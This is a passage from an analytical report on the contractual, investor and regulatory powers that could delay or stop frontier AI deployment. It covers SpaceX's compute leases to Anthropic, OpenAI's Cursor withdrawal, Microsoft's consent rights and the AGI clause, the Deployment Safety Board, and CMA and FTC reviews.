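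If SpaceX reached the same conclusion in December 2026, it would have to wait even longer, because it could not give notice until the lock-ins ended. Anthropic would then have roughly four or five months left under one agreement and six or seven under the other.

When the notice period ended, Anthropic would still have the model and could run it elsewhere. According to Tesla Mag, Anthropic keeps ownership of its models and data under the agreements.

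Notice of termination would be more effective at stopping a model that has not been trained yet. A large training run needs many chips in one place for weeks or months, so a developer that had planned to use Colossus would have to find another cluster of that size or postpone the run. Mayer Brown's *Portability of AI Compute Infrastructure in AI Acquisitions* (2026), a law firm's guide for companies buying AI businesses, warns that a customer that loses committed capacity may be unable to replace it on similar terms within a reasonable time.

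A notice might also alert regulators and Anthropic's other suppliers, some of which may have powers that take effect sooner. SpaceX is now a listed company and would probably have to tell its shareholders that its largest customer was leaving. But it could do so without mentioning safety, and the regulators and suppliers might assume the cause was a dispute about price.

SpaceX probably also has a right to suspend service, which would be faster than ending the agreements, but public accounts of them do not describe one. Without that right, SpaceX would breach a contract worth $3.1 billion a month if it switched off the machines.

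### What SpaceX would gain and lose

In its report for the third quarter of 2026, SpaceX attributed 34.5% of its $14.58 billion revenue, or about $5 billion, to an unnamed "Customer B". IBTimes UK relays a Bloomberg report, based on one person familiar with the matter, that the customer is Anthropic. At $3.1 billion a month, Anthropic would pay $9.3 billion a quarter, nearly two-thirds of SpaceX's total third-quarter revenue.

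Udinmwen (2026) goes further in *SpaceX earns billions renting AI compute to Anthropic and Google*, saying that rent from those two customers makes up more than half of SpaceX's revenue. That looks too high for the third quarter. According to Tesla Mag's breakdown, the entire AI division, which also sells Grok and a coding tool called Cursor, brought in 51.9% of revenue.

The AI division made an operating profit of only $431 million in the quarter. Most of the cost of a data center is in building it, and SpaceX would still bear that cost if the chips stood idle. If Anthropic left and nobody replaced it, the division would almost certainly lose money. SpaceX is also spending heavily on new capacity. The division invested $16.44 billion in the third quarter, and IT之家's late-November report in Chinese, *马斯克再谈 SpaceX 算力对外租赁，嘲讽对手是“伪超大规模厂商”*, puts planned capital spending on compute at $390 billion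 for 2027.

SpaceX would nevertheless have a use for the chips. It trains Grok 5 at Colossus II, where Anthropic also rents capacity, and it acknowledges in its prospectus that it has to balance its own needs against Anthropic's. If it took the chips back, it could train Grok faster while slowing a competitor. Musk's remark in May about needing the capacity back shows that he had considered reclaiming it.

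Musk may not be in a hurry. SpaceX's prospectus described the deal as a way to "monetize unused compute capacity", as quoted in The Deep Dive's *SpaceX S-1 Reveals Anthropic Is Paying $1.25 Billion a Month*. Colossus 1 may also be awkward for SpaceX to use. *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic* (Constantin, 2026) cites a June Bloomberg report that SpaceX had run into network delays and mismatched chips when it tried to connect the site to its other data centers. Musk has also reportedly told his engineers to put revenue per chip ahead of AI benchmark scores.

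SpaceX could also use its cancellation right to charge Anthropic more. On a podcast on 8 November, the venture capitalist Chamath Palihapitiya said that if new data centers became hard to build, SpaceX could cancel and then offer Anthropic a new contract at two or three times the price, which Anthropic would have almost no choice but to accept. IT之家's *马斯克回应SpaceX与Anthropic算力协议* (2026) reports both his remarks and Musk's reply that the clause works in both directions, because SpaceX would earn less if compute became plentiful and cheap.

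Prices in late November gave each of them some support. SpaceX cut its rates for small clusters of Nvidia's Blackwell chips from about $15 an hour per chip to between $10 and $12. Musk said that rents for large clusters suited to training were still rising, and that only customers wanting fewer than about 5,000 chips were paying less. If Musk is right, Palihapitiya's plan would still threaten Anthropic, because it rents far more than 5,000 chips.

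In May, Roytburg asked outside analysts about Musk's motives. Gene Munster, an investor, gave the deal an 80% chance of still existing in two years. He said the risk was "less about the actual provision" and mostly that Musk might change his mind.

### Has either side given notice?

Neither company was publicly known to have given notice of cancellation by early December 2026. This means little, because under the published terms neither could cancel before January.

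There have been hints that Anthropic might leave first. On 11 November an X account circulated a summary of a meeting between Anthropic and financial analysts, according to which the SpaceX contract would end by mid-2027. Infobae noted that neither company had confirmed this. Musk replied that SpaceX would gladly take the capacity back but expected the opposite to happen.

A week later, in an interview at the *New York Times* DealBook Summit, he said that Anthropic had told him it was extremely likely to keep renting, and that it would most probably want another 10 gigawatts. Colossus 1 supplies a little over 0.3 gigawatts. He said this the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, and he has an obvious interest in SpaceX's shareholders believing it.

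Asianet Newsable's *Elon Musk Names 2 Anthropic Favorites Ahead Of Its IPO* quotes Musk as saying later in the same interview that he would end the contracts "if I feel Anthropic is doing something really terrible for the world." He had just said that either party could terminate them, which suggests that he was thinking of the ordinary right to leave on notice and not of a special clause about humanity. That would also explain why his feeling would be enough, since the ordinary right doesn't require a reason.

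The most specific report came on 25 November from the research firm SemiAnalysis. According to Sen's *Elon Musk's SpaceX Slashes Nvidia Blackwell GPU Rental Rates*, SemiAnalysis found that Anthropic will not renew its lease on about 50,000 H200 chips, an older Nvidia model, and that SpaceX is offering them to new tenants for early 2027 at around $5 an hour each. Neither company had confirmed this. At that price the chips would bring in about $180 million a month, roughly 6% of what Anthropic is due to pay SpaceX. Anthropic also could not cancel that contract until January, and then only on 90 days' notice, so delivery in early 2027 would be tight. The report would fit better with a smaller lease that expires on its own, or with a handover the two companies have agreed.

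### When the customer gets a new owner

A contract can also let one party terminate when the other comes under new control, an event lawyers call a change of control. This right falls between termination for cause and termination for convenience, because the party using it needs a triggering event but doesn't have to show wrongdoing.

Mayer Brown finds such terms common in contracts for AI computing. Many such contracts forbid customers to transfer them without the provider's consent, and treat a sale of the customer's business as a transfer. A provider that may refuse consent in its "sole discretion" can ask for concessions in return for giving it. Some contracts bar transfers to the provider's competitors. If a sale goes ahead without consent, the provider may be able to end the contract, raise the price or demand all remaining committed spending at once.

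If one of Anthropic's cloud contracts had such a clause, the provider could end the contract if a reckless owner took over Anthropic, but not if Anthropic released a dangerous model under its existing owner.

OpenAI used a right of this kind in August 2026, though here it was the supplier and the contract covered access to its models. The customer was Cursor, a popular tool for writing software with AI. SpaceX completed its $60 billion purchase of Cursor on 14 August, and two weeks later OpenAI announced that it would end the contract, with a proposed cut-off of 12 November. *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* (2026) explains that the contract gave OpenAI only a limited time to cancel after a change of control, and that OpenAI was giving the longest notice it could. The cut-off fell exactly 90 days after the purchase closed, so the contract may have set the last possible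 date at 90 days after a change of control.

OpenAI said it could not be confident that SpaceX would respect its terms. After Musk bought Twitter, the company had broken a contract with OpenAI, and Musk had admitted under oath that xAI had violated OpenAI's terms of service. Both businesses now belong to SpaceX. OpenAI also said it had a new level of responsibility for how customers used GPT-6 Astra, which was about to come out.

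These are serious reasons, but OpenAI did not have to prove any of them to use its right. It also stood to gain from the withdrawal because it sells its own coding tool, Codex. *OpenAI’s Cursor Withdrawal Heats Up the Battle for Agentic Coding* (2026), a commentary by the market research firm IDC, described the withdrawal as turning access to models into a competitive weapon that strengthened Codex.

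Even after the planned cut-off, programmers could have kept using OpenAI's models inside Cursor by opening their own OpenAI accounts and paying standard prices. OpenAI could still have enforced its terms against each of them directly. OpenAI planned to start withholding future models much sooner than the cut-off, because it did not have to give notice before withholding a model that Cursor did not yet have.

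OpenAI extended Cursor's access past 12 November without setting a new cutoff date. On 2 December it announced a new agreement with SpaceX, which had just renamed the tool Grok Build. Reuters' *OpenAI reverses plan to cut SpaceX-owned Grok Build access to its models* (2026) reports that the tool will offer all GPT-6 models, including Astra, and that the deal contains stronger protections on how SpaceX and its customers may use the models and their outputs. The companies did not disclose the price.

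OpenAI attributed the change to technical progress by the two teams, according to *OpenAI reverses Cursor cutoff and keeps its models in SpaceX's Grok Build* (Constantin, 2026). Clubic's *OpenAI fait volte-face* repeats TechCrunch's suggestion of commercial motives but cautions that nothing confirms them. OpenAI wants revenue before its own sale of shares, while SpaceX had just paid $60 billion for the tool and might like OpenAI as a tenant in its data centers. OpenAI may well have used its notice to win protections it needed. Neither company has published those protections, so outsiders cannot check whether they address the concern about broken contracts that OpenAI gave as its reason in August.

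## Consent and exclusivity: Microsoft and OpenAI

A consent right lets its holder block a named step at once, whereas SpaceX's right to leave on notice takes months to have any effect. Microsoft has had consent rights of this kind over OpenAI since 2019. Outsiders know an unusual amount about them because a lawsuit by Elon Musk, an OpenAI co-founder, against both companies has put contracts, emails and sworn testimony on the public record. Musk accuses OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, of abandoning the company's nonprofit mission. GeekWire, a Seattle technology news site, reviewed more than 200 of the documents and cautions that they are a partial record, selected to support Musk's claims.

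A claim that Microsoft had "a veto" over OpenAI could refer to any of four powers. A veto over release would let Microsoft keep a finished model out of use altogether. A veto over the sales channel would let it decide only where OpenAI sells the model. Microsoft could block a sale through Amazon's cloud, but OpenAI could still offer the model on Microsoft's Azure. A right of first refusal on compute would let Microsoft match another provider's offer of new capacity, such as a data center from Oracle. If Microsoft declined, OpenAI could accept Oracle's offer. A veto over restructuring would let Microsoft block changes to the company itself, such as a merger, but not the sale of a model.

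The table sets out what is publicly known about each right.

| Right | 2019 to October 2025 | October 2025 to April 2026 | Since 27 April 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Veto over releasing a model | None known, though the companies reviewed some models jointly from 2021 | None known | None known |
| Veto over the sales channel | Exclusive cloud rights | API sold only on Azure; other products allowed on any cloud | None, but products ship first on Azure |
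| First claim on compute | Exclusive supplier at first, later a right of first refusal | None | None |
| Veto over restructuring | Yes | Not public | Not public |

### What Microsoft bought in 2019

In July 2019, Microsoft agreed to invest $1 billion in OpenAI, with an option on a second billion. In return, it received exclusive rights to supply OpenAI's cloud computing and a commercial licence to OpenAI's technology. OpenAI said at the time that it needed a lot of capital for computing and that building a product to pay for it "would mean changing our focus", so it preferred to license some of its technology and let Microsoft sell it.

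Microsoft's executives gave each other reasons that were more commercial. Kevin Scott, the chief technology officer, wrote in June 2019 that he had become "very, very worried" about how far ahead Google was in training models. Amy Hood, the finance chief, noted that if OpenAI succeeded, Microsoft would make its real money from Azure.

The agreement also gave Microsoft approval rights over "Major Decisions", according to an internal OpenAI memo that GeekWire found among the exhibits. These included changes to the company's structure, payments to its investing partners, and any merger or dissolution. Each decision needed approval from partners who had together contributed a majority of the money. Microsoft had contributed 85%, so none could pass without its approval. Microsoft had no seat on OpenAI's board, which did not consult it before dismissing Altman in November 2023.

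The Major Decisions that GeekWire reports do not include releasing a model, although the list may be incomplete. OpenAI does not seem to have treated releases as needing anyone's formal consent. When it launched ChatGPT in November 2022, two of its board members, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, found out from screenshots on social media. Altman described the launch as a "research preview" of existing technology.

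Exclusive rights over compute may have come closer to a veto than anything on the list. In 2017, two years before the investment, OpenAI asked Microsoft for about 10,000 servers to train a system to play the video game Dota 2. A Microsoft executive told the chief executive, Satya Nadella, that the cost made the idea "a non-starter", and Microsoft turned OpenAI down. OpenAI took the project to Google. After 2019, an exclusive contract would presumably have prevented OpenAI from turning to another provider, so Microsoft might have been able to stop a training run by refusing to supply the machines. OpenAI's finance chief wrote in January 2026 that the company had relied on a single compute provider three years earlier. Microsoft isn't known to have used that dependence to slow OpenAI down.

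### The Deployment Safety Board

In October 2015, before OpenAI existed, Altman proposed to Musk that a Safety Board outside the research team act as the "second key" for releasing anything dangerous, according to The Verge's *All the evidence revealed so far in Musk v. Altman* (2026). A month later he suggested writing a similar rule into the bylaws and the researchers' employment contracts.

Microsoft and OpenAI set up a joint Deployment Safety Board in 2021, which Microsoft (2023) described in a policy statement for the British government's AI Safety Summit. The two companies agreed on capability thresholds. A model that crossed one needed a review before its first release and before "downstream deployment", which would include building it into a product such as Microsoft's search engine, Bing. Staff at the two companies prepared documents for the board on how they had measured and reduced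 the model's risks, including the results of attempts to make it misbehave. Microsoft then carried out a separate safety review of each product that used the model. The board had reviewed several models by October 2023, including GPT-4.

Microsoft's description did not say who sat on the board, how many members came from each company, how they reached a decision, or what happened if they disagreed. Most importantly, it described a duty to review but never stated that a model had to stay unreleased if the board objected. The arrangement had a trigger for review, but no known remedy if a company released a model over the board's objection. If the board could block a release, this was the closest Microsoft ever came to sharing a veto over releases, and OpenAI would have held the same power over Microsoft.

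A trigger based on capability could also have let important releases through. It catches a new, more powerful model but might not catch a new way of offering an old one to the public, which is how Altman described ChatGPT.

### GPT-4 in India

In the best-known failure of the process, Microsoft reportedly tested GPT-4 quietly on Bing users in India in 2022 without clearance from the joint board. Microsoft initially denied this and later confirmed it. Madhyamam's *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims* relays the account from an April 2026 *New Yorker* investigation by Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz, who drew on more than 100 interviews and on internal documents. The investigation also found that OpenAI had advised against the test.

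Signs of the test had emerged earlier. In February 2023, Fortune (2023) reported that users in India appeared to have encountered Bing's new chatbot months before. A Microsoft spokesperson told Semafor that month that the company had begun testing a chat feature in India in late 2020, using "earlier models". That statement leaves open which model Bing was running in India by 2022.

OpenAI had reportedly objected to the wider launch as well. Digital Trends' *Microsoft may have ignored warnings about Bing Chat’s unhinged responses* cites a *Wall Street Journal* report that OpenAI warned Microsoft about "inaccurate or bizarre" answers if it built an early version of GPT-4 into Bing. Microsoft released the chatbot anyway. It said it had tested the product extensively with OpenAI, opened it first to a limited group, and capped the number of exchanges in each conversation.

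In India, Microsoft deployed the model although OpenAI urged caution. This reverses the usual expectation that a partner's consent right will hold the developer back. Microsoft had a licence to OpenAI's technology and its own machines to run it, so OpenAI could do little beyond persuasion unless the contract let it withdraw the model. A licence of this kind adds a second company that can release the model, so a safety review has to bind both. Nobody has reported any penalty for skipping the review in India.

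It is unclear whether the board still meets. The two companies did not mention it when they announced new terms in October 2025 or April 2026. The terms that the California Attorney General (2025) negotiated for OpenAI's restructuring give an "effective approval right" to the safety committee of OpenAI's own nonprofit.

### The AGI clause

In its 2019 announcement, OpenAI offered Microsoft only its "pre-AGI technologies". The contract, which became a trial exhibit, defines AGI (artificial general intelligence) as "a highly autonomous system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable ...", according to *Microsoft and OpenAI’s definition of AGI was just revealed* (2026). Only OpenAI's board could declare that the company had built such a system. After such a declaration, Microsoft could keep using the models it already had but risked losing access to anything more advanced, as Ticong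 (2025) explains in *Microsoft, OpenAI Rewrite Partnership Rules Amid AGI Power Rebalance*.

In 2023 the companies added a profit threshold to their definition of AGI, according to a report by The Information quoted in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026). OpenAI would reach AGI only when its systems could generate the maximum profits due to its earliest investors, about $100 billion. This test gave Microsoft some protection against an early declaration of AGI, but it did not measure whether a system was dangerous.

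If OpenAI had finished a model in 2024 that met the definition of AGI, and its board had declared AGI, Microsoft would have had no right to put that model into Azure or its office software. OpenAI could still have released it to the public immediately through ChatGPT, or kept it for its own researchers. Microsoft could not make the declaration itself, and would have gained no power over the model if OpenAI made it.

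The clause could have limited deployment by keeping a new model from Microsoft's customers. But OpenAI's board could use it only for a system that met the definition of AGI, and a model can be dangerous long before it reaches that point. A model that was good at breaking into computers but mediocre at everything else would not have qualified. OpenAI also had a financial reason to declare AGI early, because doing so would have freed its best technology from Microsoft's licence, and Microsoft had an equally strong reason to dispute such a declaration.

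In October 2025 the companies took the final word away from OpenAI's board. OpenAI (2025) announced that an independent expert panel would verify any declaration, without naming the panel's members. The panel could not start a review itself, since it had nothing to verify until OpenAI declared AGI. Its verdict would affect several commercial terms:

- Microsoft's exclusive rights and Azure's exclusive hold on the API would last until AGI.
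- OpenAI's revenue-share payments would continue until the panel verified AGI.
- Microsoft's access to OpenAI's confidential research methods would end when the panel verified AGI, or in 2030 if that came first.

Microsoft's licence to models and products no longer depended on the panel. It ran through 2032 and covered models built after AGI, "with appropriate safety guardrails", a phrase the companies have not explained. The research rights also covered models that OpenAI meant only for internal use, so Microsoft may have been able to learn about risky systems the public had never seen. However, none of the published terms let Microsoft object to OpenAI running them.

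The October terms contained one restriction on how powerful a model could be, and it applied to Microsoft. If Microsoft used OpenAI's technology to pursue AGI before OpenAI had declared AGI achieved, Microsoft's models had to stay under a limit on computing power. The limit was well above what the leading models of the time required, so it would not have constrained Microsoft at first. The companies did not say whether the limit was meant for safety or to keep Microsoft from overtaking OpenAI with OpenAI's own methods.

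The clause seems to have ended on 27 April 2026. Under that day's amendment, OpenAI pays Microsoft a share of revenue through 2030 "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Willison takes this to mean that the clause has ended, and The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft rewrite their deal* reaches the same conclusion. The companies did not mention the panel in their announcement, so the panel may still decide when Microsoft loses access to research methods.

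### Consent to the 2025 restructuring

Microsoft's approval right over Major Decisions benefited it most in 2025. OpenAI had announced in December 2024 that it would drop its "capped-profit" structure, which limited what investors could earn. It wanted to turn its business into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company that also has a stated public purpose. Michael Wetter, a Microsoft executive who works on acquisitions and investments, testified that Microsoft's approval rights covered this change. He also stressed that Microsoft had "zero voting rights" on the board.

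A large investment in OpenAI, led by the Japanese group SoftBank, depended on OpenAI completing its restructuring by the end of 2025. If Microsoft had refused consent to the restructuring, it would have blocked the investment too.

Microsoft and OpenAI bargained hard over what OpenAI was worth. Under the old structure, Microsoft had a target return on its investment. A January 2023 memo to its board put the target at $92 billion on $13 billion invested, California Insider reports from the trial. To exchange that claim for ordinary shares, the companies had to value the whole business, and a low value would probably have suited Microsoft. Morgan Stanley, working for Microsoft, estimated OpenAI's value at between $122 billion and $177 billion, and Goldman Sachs, working for OpenAI, estimated it at $353 billion. A claim worth $50 billion, for instance, would be 41% of the company at the lowest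 of these values but only 14% at the highest.

Microsoft and OpenAI settled on a 32.5% stake for Microsoft. New investment had diluted it to about 27%, worth roughly $135 billion, by the time the deal closed on 28 October. OpenAI also promised to buy another $250 billion of Azure services, and Microsoft gave up its right of first refusal on compute. Six days later OpenAI signed a seven-year, $38 billion contract with AWS, which Microsoft might have had the chance to match under the old terms.

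Microsoft could have made its consent that autumn conditional on OpenAI submitting its models to outside testing, or letting Microsoft delay a release it considered unsafe. The companies announced no such term. They did announce that OpenAI "is now able" to publish the weights of models that meet certain capability criteria, which suggests that the contract had previously restricted open releases. The companies have not published the criteria, which may be meant to keep dangerous models out of circulation or to stop OpenAI giving away models that Azure sells.

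This looks much more like hold-up than supervision. In a hold-up, one side uses the other's dependence to get better terms. Microsoft would answer that it was entitled to a good price. Nadella argued similarly at the trial. When Musk's lawyer remarked that a $92 billion return was "not bad", he replied that Microsoft had taken a real risk and the figure could as easily have been zero or negative.

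### Selling on Amazon's cloud

Under the October terms, API products that OpenAI developed with other companies had to run on Azure, while non-API products could run on any cloud. OpenAI tested that boundary in February 2026 through a deal with Amazon. According to Marketing Edge, a Nigerian trade publication that cites Reuters, Amazon agreed to invest up to $50 billion in OpenAI, and AWS was to become the only outside cloud company distributing Frontier, OpenAI's platform for businesses.

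On 27 February, the day OpenAI announced new funding, Microsoft and OpenAI said in a joint statement that nothing in their relationship had changed and that their agreements had "always contemplated" partnerships like the one with Amazon (OpenAI, 2026). They also described Microsoft's exclusive right more narrowly than they had in October, saying that Azure was the only cloud for "stateless" APIs.

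A stateless API keeps nothing between requests, so a customer's software has to send everything the model needs with each call. With a stateful service, which stores information between requests, an AI agent could work on a company's accounts for a week and resume each morning where it had stopped. Azure would host any stateless API calls that came out of the Amazon partnership, as well as Frontier itself. This implies that Amazon could host at least some stateful services.

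An agent with a memory still has to call a model at every step. If the agent runs on AWS, Microsoft could argue that each call is a stateless request and must run on Azure. OpenAI could reply that the customer is buying an agent rather than an API, and that the October terms allow the agent to run anywhere. The published wording supports either argument, though the full contract may be clearer.

Little has been reported about what Microsoft threatened. The Decoder, citing The Information, reports that Microsoft worried OpenAI's plan to offer products on AWS could violate the Azure contract, and that this concern prompted the renegotiation. Marketing Edge describes "legal tension" between the companies. Neither account says that Microsoft formally accused OpenAI of a breach, and Microsoft is not known to have sued.

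If Microsoft had sued and won, OpenAI would have had to move the disputed service to Azure or stop offering it through Amazon, but its models would have stayed on sale.

### The April 2026 amendment

Altman and Nadella reportedly negotiated the settlement themselves over several weeks. OpenAI (2026) and Microsoft (2026) published the same summary of it on 27 April. OpenAI may now sell all its products through any cloud provider. Microsoft keeps its licence through 2032, but OpenAI can license the same technology to others. Microsoft stopped paying OpenAI a share of its sales of OpenAI models. According to The Information, that share had been 20%. OpenAI's payments to Microsoft continue through 2030 at the same percentage, up to an undisclosed total.

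Foley (2026) notes in *Microsoft, OpenAI Amend Their Agreement Again* that OpenAI already had deals with AWS and Google Cloud, and describes the amendment as giving OpenAI Microsoft's official permission. That makes the amendment partly a waiver, because Microsoft dropped its objection in return for better financial terms. OpenAI's revenue chief, Denise Dresser, welcomed the amendment in a post because it would make OpenAI's products "available across all clouds" (quoted in w.media, *Microsoft and OpenAI revise partnership terms on cloud access*).

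The companies said the amendment was meant to simplify the partnership and give both of them flexibility and certainty. Neither claimed that selling through Amazon would have been less safe, or that Azure's exclusivity had protected anyone. They could have made a safety argument, since every additional cloud that hosts a model must protect its weights from theft.

Exclusivity also gave Microsoft power to interrupt OpenAI's deployments, a side effect that neither company discussed. In January 2026 nearly every business that used OpenAI's models through an API depended on Azure, so Microsoft could have cut most of them off at once if it had found grounds to suspend the service. By September OpenAI was launching GPT-6 Astra on AWS as well as Azure. Microsoft's power shrank because the two companies settled a commercial dispute, and nothing suggests that either of them considered this effect.

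Microsoft may have kept a little of that power through its right to have OpenAI's products launch first on Azure. The companies made an exception for when Microsoft "cannot and chooses not to support the necessary capabilities". Read literally, the exception requires Microsoft to be both unable and unwilling. If Microsoft could host a new model but refused because it thought the model unsafe, the exception would not apply, and OpenAI might have to wait before selling the model elsewhere. Foley reads the condition as "unable or unwilling", in which case a refusal would free OpenAI to launch on another cloud. Her reading makes more commercial sense, because OpenAI is unlikely to have agreed that Microsoft could delay any product by declining to host it. The companies have not published the clause or said how long Azure's head start lasts.

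## Investors: votes, conditional money and influence without a formal right

Microsoft could delay OpenAI's restructuring because it had bought an approval right along with its stake. Other investors in a frontier developer may have to rely on votes, a board seat, or conditions on money they have promised but not yet paid. They may also have influence outside any contract, and in November 2023 that kind of influence helped reverse a decision by OpenAI's board.

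### What an investor can ask for

Holders of ordinary shares elect the board and vote on a few large matters such as mergers, but they don't vote on products. To stop a release, holders of most of the votes would have to elect new directors, who would then have to instruct or replace the chief executive. By then, customers might have been using the model for months.

A board seat gives an investor more direct influence, since a majority of directors can order management to delay a model. But each director has one vote, and under American law a director owes loyalty to the company, even if an investor chose her. She could vote to delay Claude because she thought it was dangerous, but voting to delay it in order to help Amazon's own models would breach that duty. Some investors settle for an observer, who may attend board meetings but can't vote.

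Investors usually also negotiate protective provisions, which are consent rights over decisions that could reduce the value of their stake. Common examples are selling the company, issuing new shares that rank ahead of existing ones, and borrowing above a set amount. Releasing a model isn't normally on the list. An investor might try to argue that a provision on selling major assets extends to publishing a model's weights, because publication gives away something the company could have sold. The argument would fail against an ordinary release through an API, where the developer keeps the weights.

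An investor can also attach conditions to its money, as Amazon did when it linked its instalments for Anthropic to computing capacity. The two sides can agree on any condition, so an investor could in principle pay only after outside testers had cleared the latest model. If the investor has already paid, the contract can turn its stake into debt when the developer fails to meet a condition. A shareholder gets money back only if the company pays it out or someone buys the shares, but a lender can demand a fixed sum on a fixed date, so the developer would have to find cash it had expected to keep.

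### Rights in the cloud partnerships

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) ordered companies to hand over internal documents for a study of Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and Amazon's and Google's partnerships with Anthropic. By the FTC's count, these partnerships involved more than $20 billion of investment. The FTC published its staff's report in January 2025 with many names and passages blacked out, so readers often learn that a right exists but not which company holds it.

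At least one cloud company could consult with its developer's leaders or advise them, and at least one received advance notice of important decisions. Advance notice may matter more than advice, which a developer can ignore, because these investors are also suppliers. An investor that heard about a risky release a month early might have no power over it as a shareholder, but it could check whether its cloud contract allowed it to suspend service.

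The partners also had inside information about each other's business. In at least one partnership, the companies could place engineers in each other's teams. One cloud company received weekly revenue figures and news about its developer's customers. Microsoft had an observer on the board of OpenAI's nonprofit parent for a few months. Earlier, the venture capitalist Reid Hoffman had sat on the boards of both Microsoft and OpenAI for more than three years.

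One term did affect when a developer could release a model. The FTC staff found that at least one partnership effectively required the developer to keep the models on its partner's cloud on par with those it sold directly, so it could not release a new model on its own before launching it on the partner's cloud. A partner's refusal to list the model might therefore have delayed the release, as with Microsoft's later right to have OpenAI's products launch first on Azure.

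Commercial motives are enough to explain this term. The partner wanted to stop its cloud customers from going straight to the developer for the newest model, and one cloud company called getting models at the same time its "core ask". A partner that delayed listing a model would also lose sales.

Much of the invested money came back to the investors as payment for cloud services. One cloud company reasoned that it could rent the same machines to other customers or use them internally if its developer ran out of money. An investor would therefore lose less by withdrawing than the size of its investment suggests, although the company wrote this before the far larger commitments of 2026.

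### The British test of material influence

Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) looked at the same three partnerships. It can review a deal as a merger only if one company gains at least "material influence" over another, which is the ability to influence its policy. Policy means how the company behaves in the market, including its strategy and commercial aims. The higher levels of control are de facto control, which is the ability to determine the other company's policy, and full legal control, which comes from a controlling interest. The CMA's *Microsoft Corporation’s partnership with OpenAI, Inc* (2025) gives vetoing a proposed policy as an example of influence. An investor with a veto over releases could therefore have material influence over a developer without de facto or legal control.

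Votes and board seats count towards material influence, and a company's dependence on an investor can too. For instance, an investor may have material influence if it could threaten to withdraw a loan unless the company changed course. The deal must also be large enough. In 2024, either the company receiving the investment needed UK sales above £70 million, or the two companies together had to supply at least 25% of some product or service in the UK.

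In *Alphabet Inc.'s partnership with Anthropic PBC* (2024), the CMA concluded that Google did not have enough influence over Anthropic to meet its test. Google had bought non-voting shares and had no right to a board seat. A side letter, a private agreement alongside the main contracts, let it consult with Anthropic's managers and advise them on significant business issues. The CMA accepted that such a right could help an investor influence a company, but noted that other investors in Anthropic had the same or similar rights. Google's agreements to supply computing and sell Claude weren't exclusive, so Anthropic could turn to others for both. Google signed the first version of the side letter in October 2022, but the CMA learned of the rights in it only in April 2024, while investigating Amazon.

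Amazon's rights were much like Google's. It had invested $4 billion through notes convertible into non-voting shares, and it could consult, advise and raise concerns about significant business issues. The CMA's *Summary of phase 1 decision* adds that Anthropic had to tell Amazon first about any potential change of control, so that Amazon could make a counteroffer. This right might let Amazon outbid a reckless buyer, but it would not let it block the sale.

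The CMA's *Amazon.com Inc.’s partnership with Anthropic PBC* (2024) leaves open whether all this amounted to material influence. The CMA had no power to go further because Anthropic's British sales were below the sales threshold and the two companies didn't reach the 25% share. Anthropic would almost certainly meet a sales threshold of that size now. thezvi puts its revenue for the year to September 2026 at $35 billion, and well under 1% of that would have to come from Britain to meet the threshold.

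Microsoft conceded that it had had material influence over OpenAI since 2019. The CMA investigated too late to act on that, so it asked whether Microsoft's influence had since increased to de facto control. In March 2025 it concluded that Microsoft had a "high" degree of material influence but could not determine what OpenAI did. OpenAI decided which models to develop, had found new investors and other sources of computing, and in August 2023 had launched a business version of ChatGPT aimed at Microsoft's own customers.

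OpenAI first told the inquiry that Microsoft had no material influence over it. In September 2024, as it prepared to restructure, it instead described levers that Microsoft held over five critical inputs, most of which the CMA removed from the published text. It also complained that Microsoft had an incentive to use a right over the restructuring to gain more influence elsewhere. The CMA classed that right as a type of investor financial protection, and said that the way Microsoft may have used it was consistent with a high degree of influence. OpenAI was negotiating with Microsoft at the time, which gave it a motive to complain.

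### The five days in November 2023

The CMA opened its Microsoft inquiry because of events at OpenAI in November 2023. OpenAI's nonprofit board controlled the company, and no investor had a vote on it. Three of the board's six members were senior OpenAI staff, including Altman, and three were independent. On 17 November the board dismissed Altman as chief executive. Microsoft learned of the dismissal less than an hour before the public did.

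Two days later Microsoft announced that it had hired Altman to lead a new research lab. On 20 November a large majority of OpenAI's staff signed a petition threatening to join him there unless the board reinstated him and resigned. The next morning Microsoft publicly confirmed that it would hire any of them who wanted to join. That evening OpenAI announced that Altman would return and that most of the board would leave.

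Microsoft did not need any right under its investment contract to offer OpenAI's staff jobs, because any employer may do that. But few others could have made the offer believable. Microsoft had the chips the staff would need and a licence to OpenAI's technology. Nadella said in an interview published on 21 November, which the FTC quotes, that Microsoft could continue the work if OpenAI disappeared: "We have the people, we have the compute, we have the data". The board still had the legal power to keep Altman out, but it risked being left in charge of a company with hardly any staff.

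Other investors also had some influence. Thrive Capital, a venture capital firm, was preparing to buy shares from OpenAI's employees at a price that reportedly valued the company at about $86 billion, and the sale looked doubtful without Altman. Employees therefore had a financial reason to support him, in addition to loyalty. Some investors reportedly considered suing the board, but their case would have been difficult because the directors' main duty was to the nonprofit's mission.

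The CMA called Microsoft "an influential actor, rather than a driver" of these events. Microsoft had almost no direct contact with the directors, and OpenAI's staff and executives organised the petition. Altman passed on Microsoft's views about who should join the new board, but those views were not decisive. The CMA also thought that Altman might not have returned without Microsoft's active support. Both findings are plausible, because the staff threatened to leave and Microsoft offered them jobs.

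Microsoft probably could not have stopped a release in the same way. Its offer worked because Altman and most of the staff already wanted what Microsoft wanted. If Microsoft had demanded that OpenAI withdraw ChatGPT, hundreds of employees are unlikely to have threatened to resign in support. Microsoft would instead have had to use its control over OpenAI's computing and face any consequences under the contract.

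Most of the directors who had the formal power to order a delay also lost their seats in the crisis. The board said it had dismissed Altman for a lack of candour, and no particular model was at issue, so this was not a case of investors overruling a safety decision. But any future board that wanted to halt a profitable release would have to consider whether the staff might leave with a rich investor's backing.

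Microsoft gained little formal power from the episode. It received the right to send an observer to the nonprofit's board in December 2023 and gave it up in July 2024. By January 2025 the board had grown from four members to ten, and Altman was the only executive among them.

### Money with a deadline

The investors who joined OpenAI's next large funding round had seen a nonprofit board dismiss the chief executive without asking them. Their returns were still capped, with any excess going to the nonprofit.

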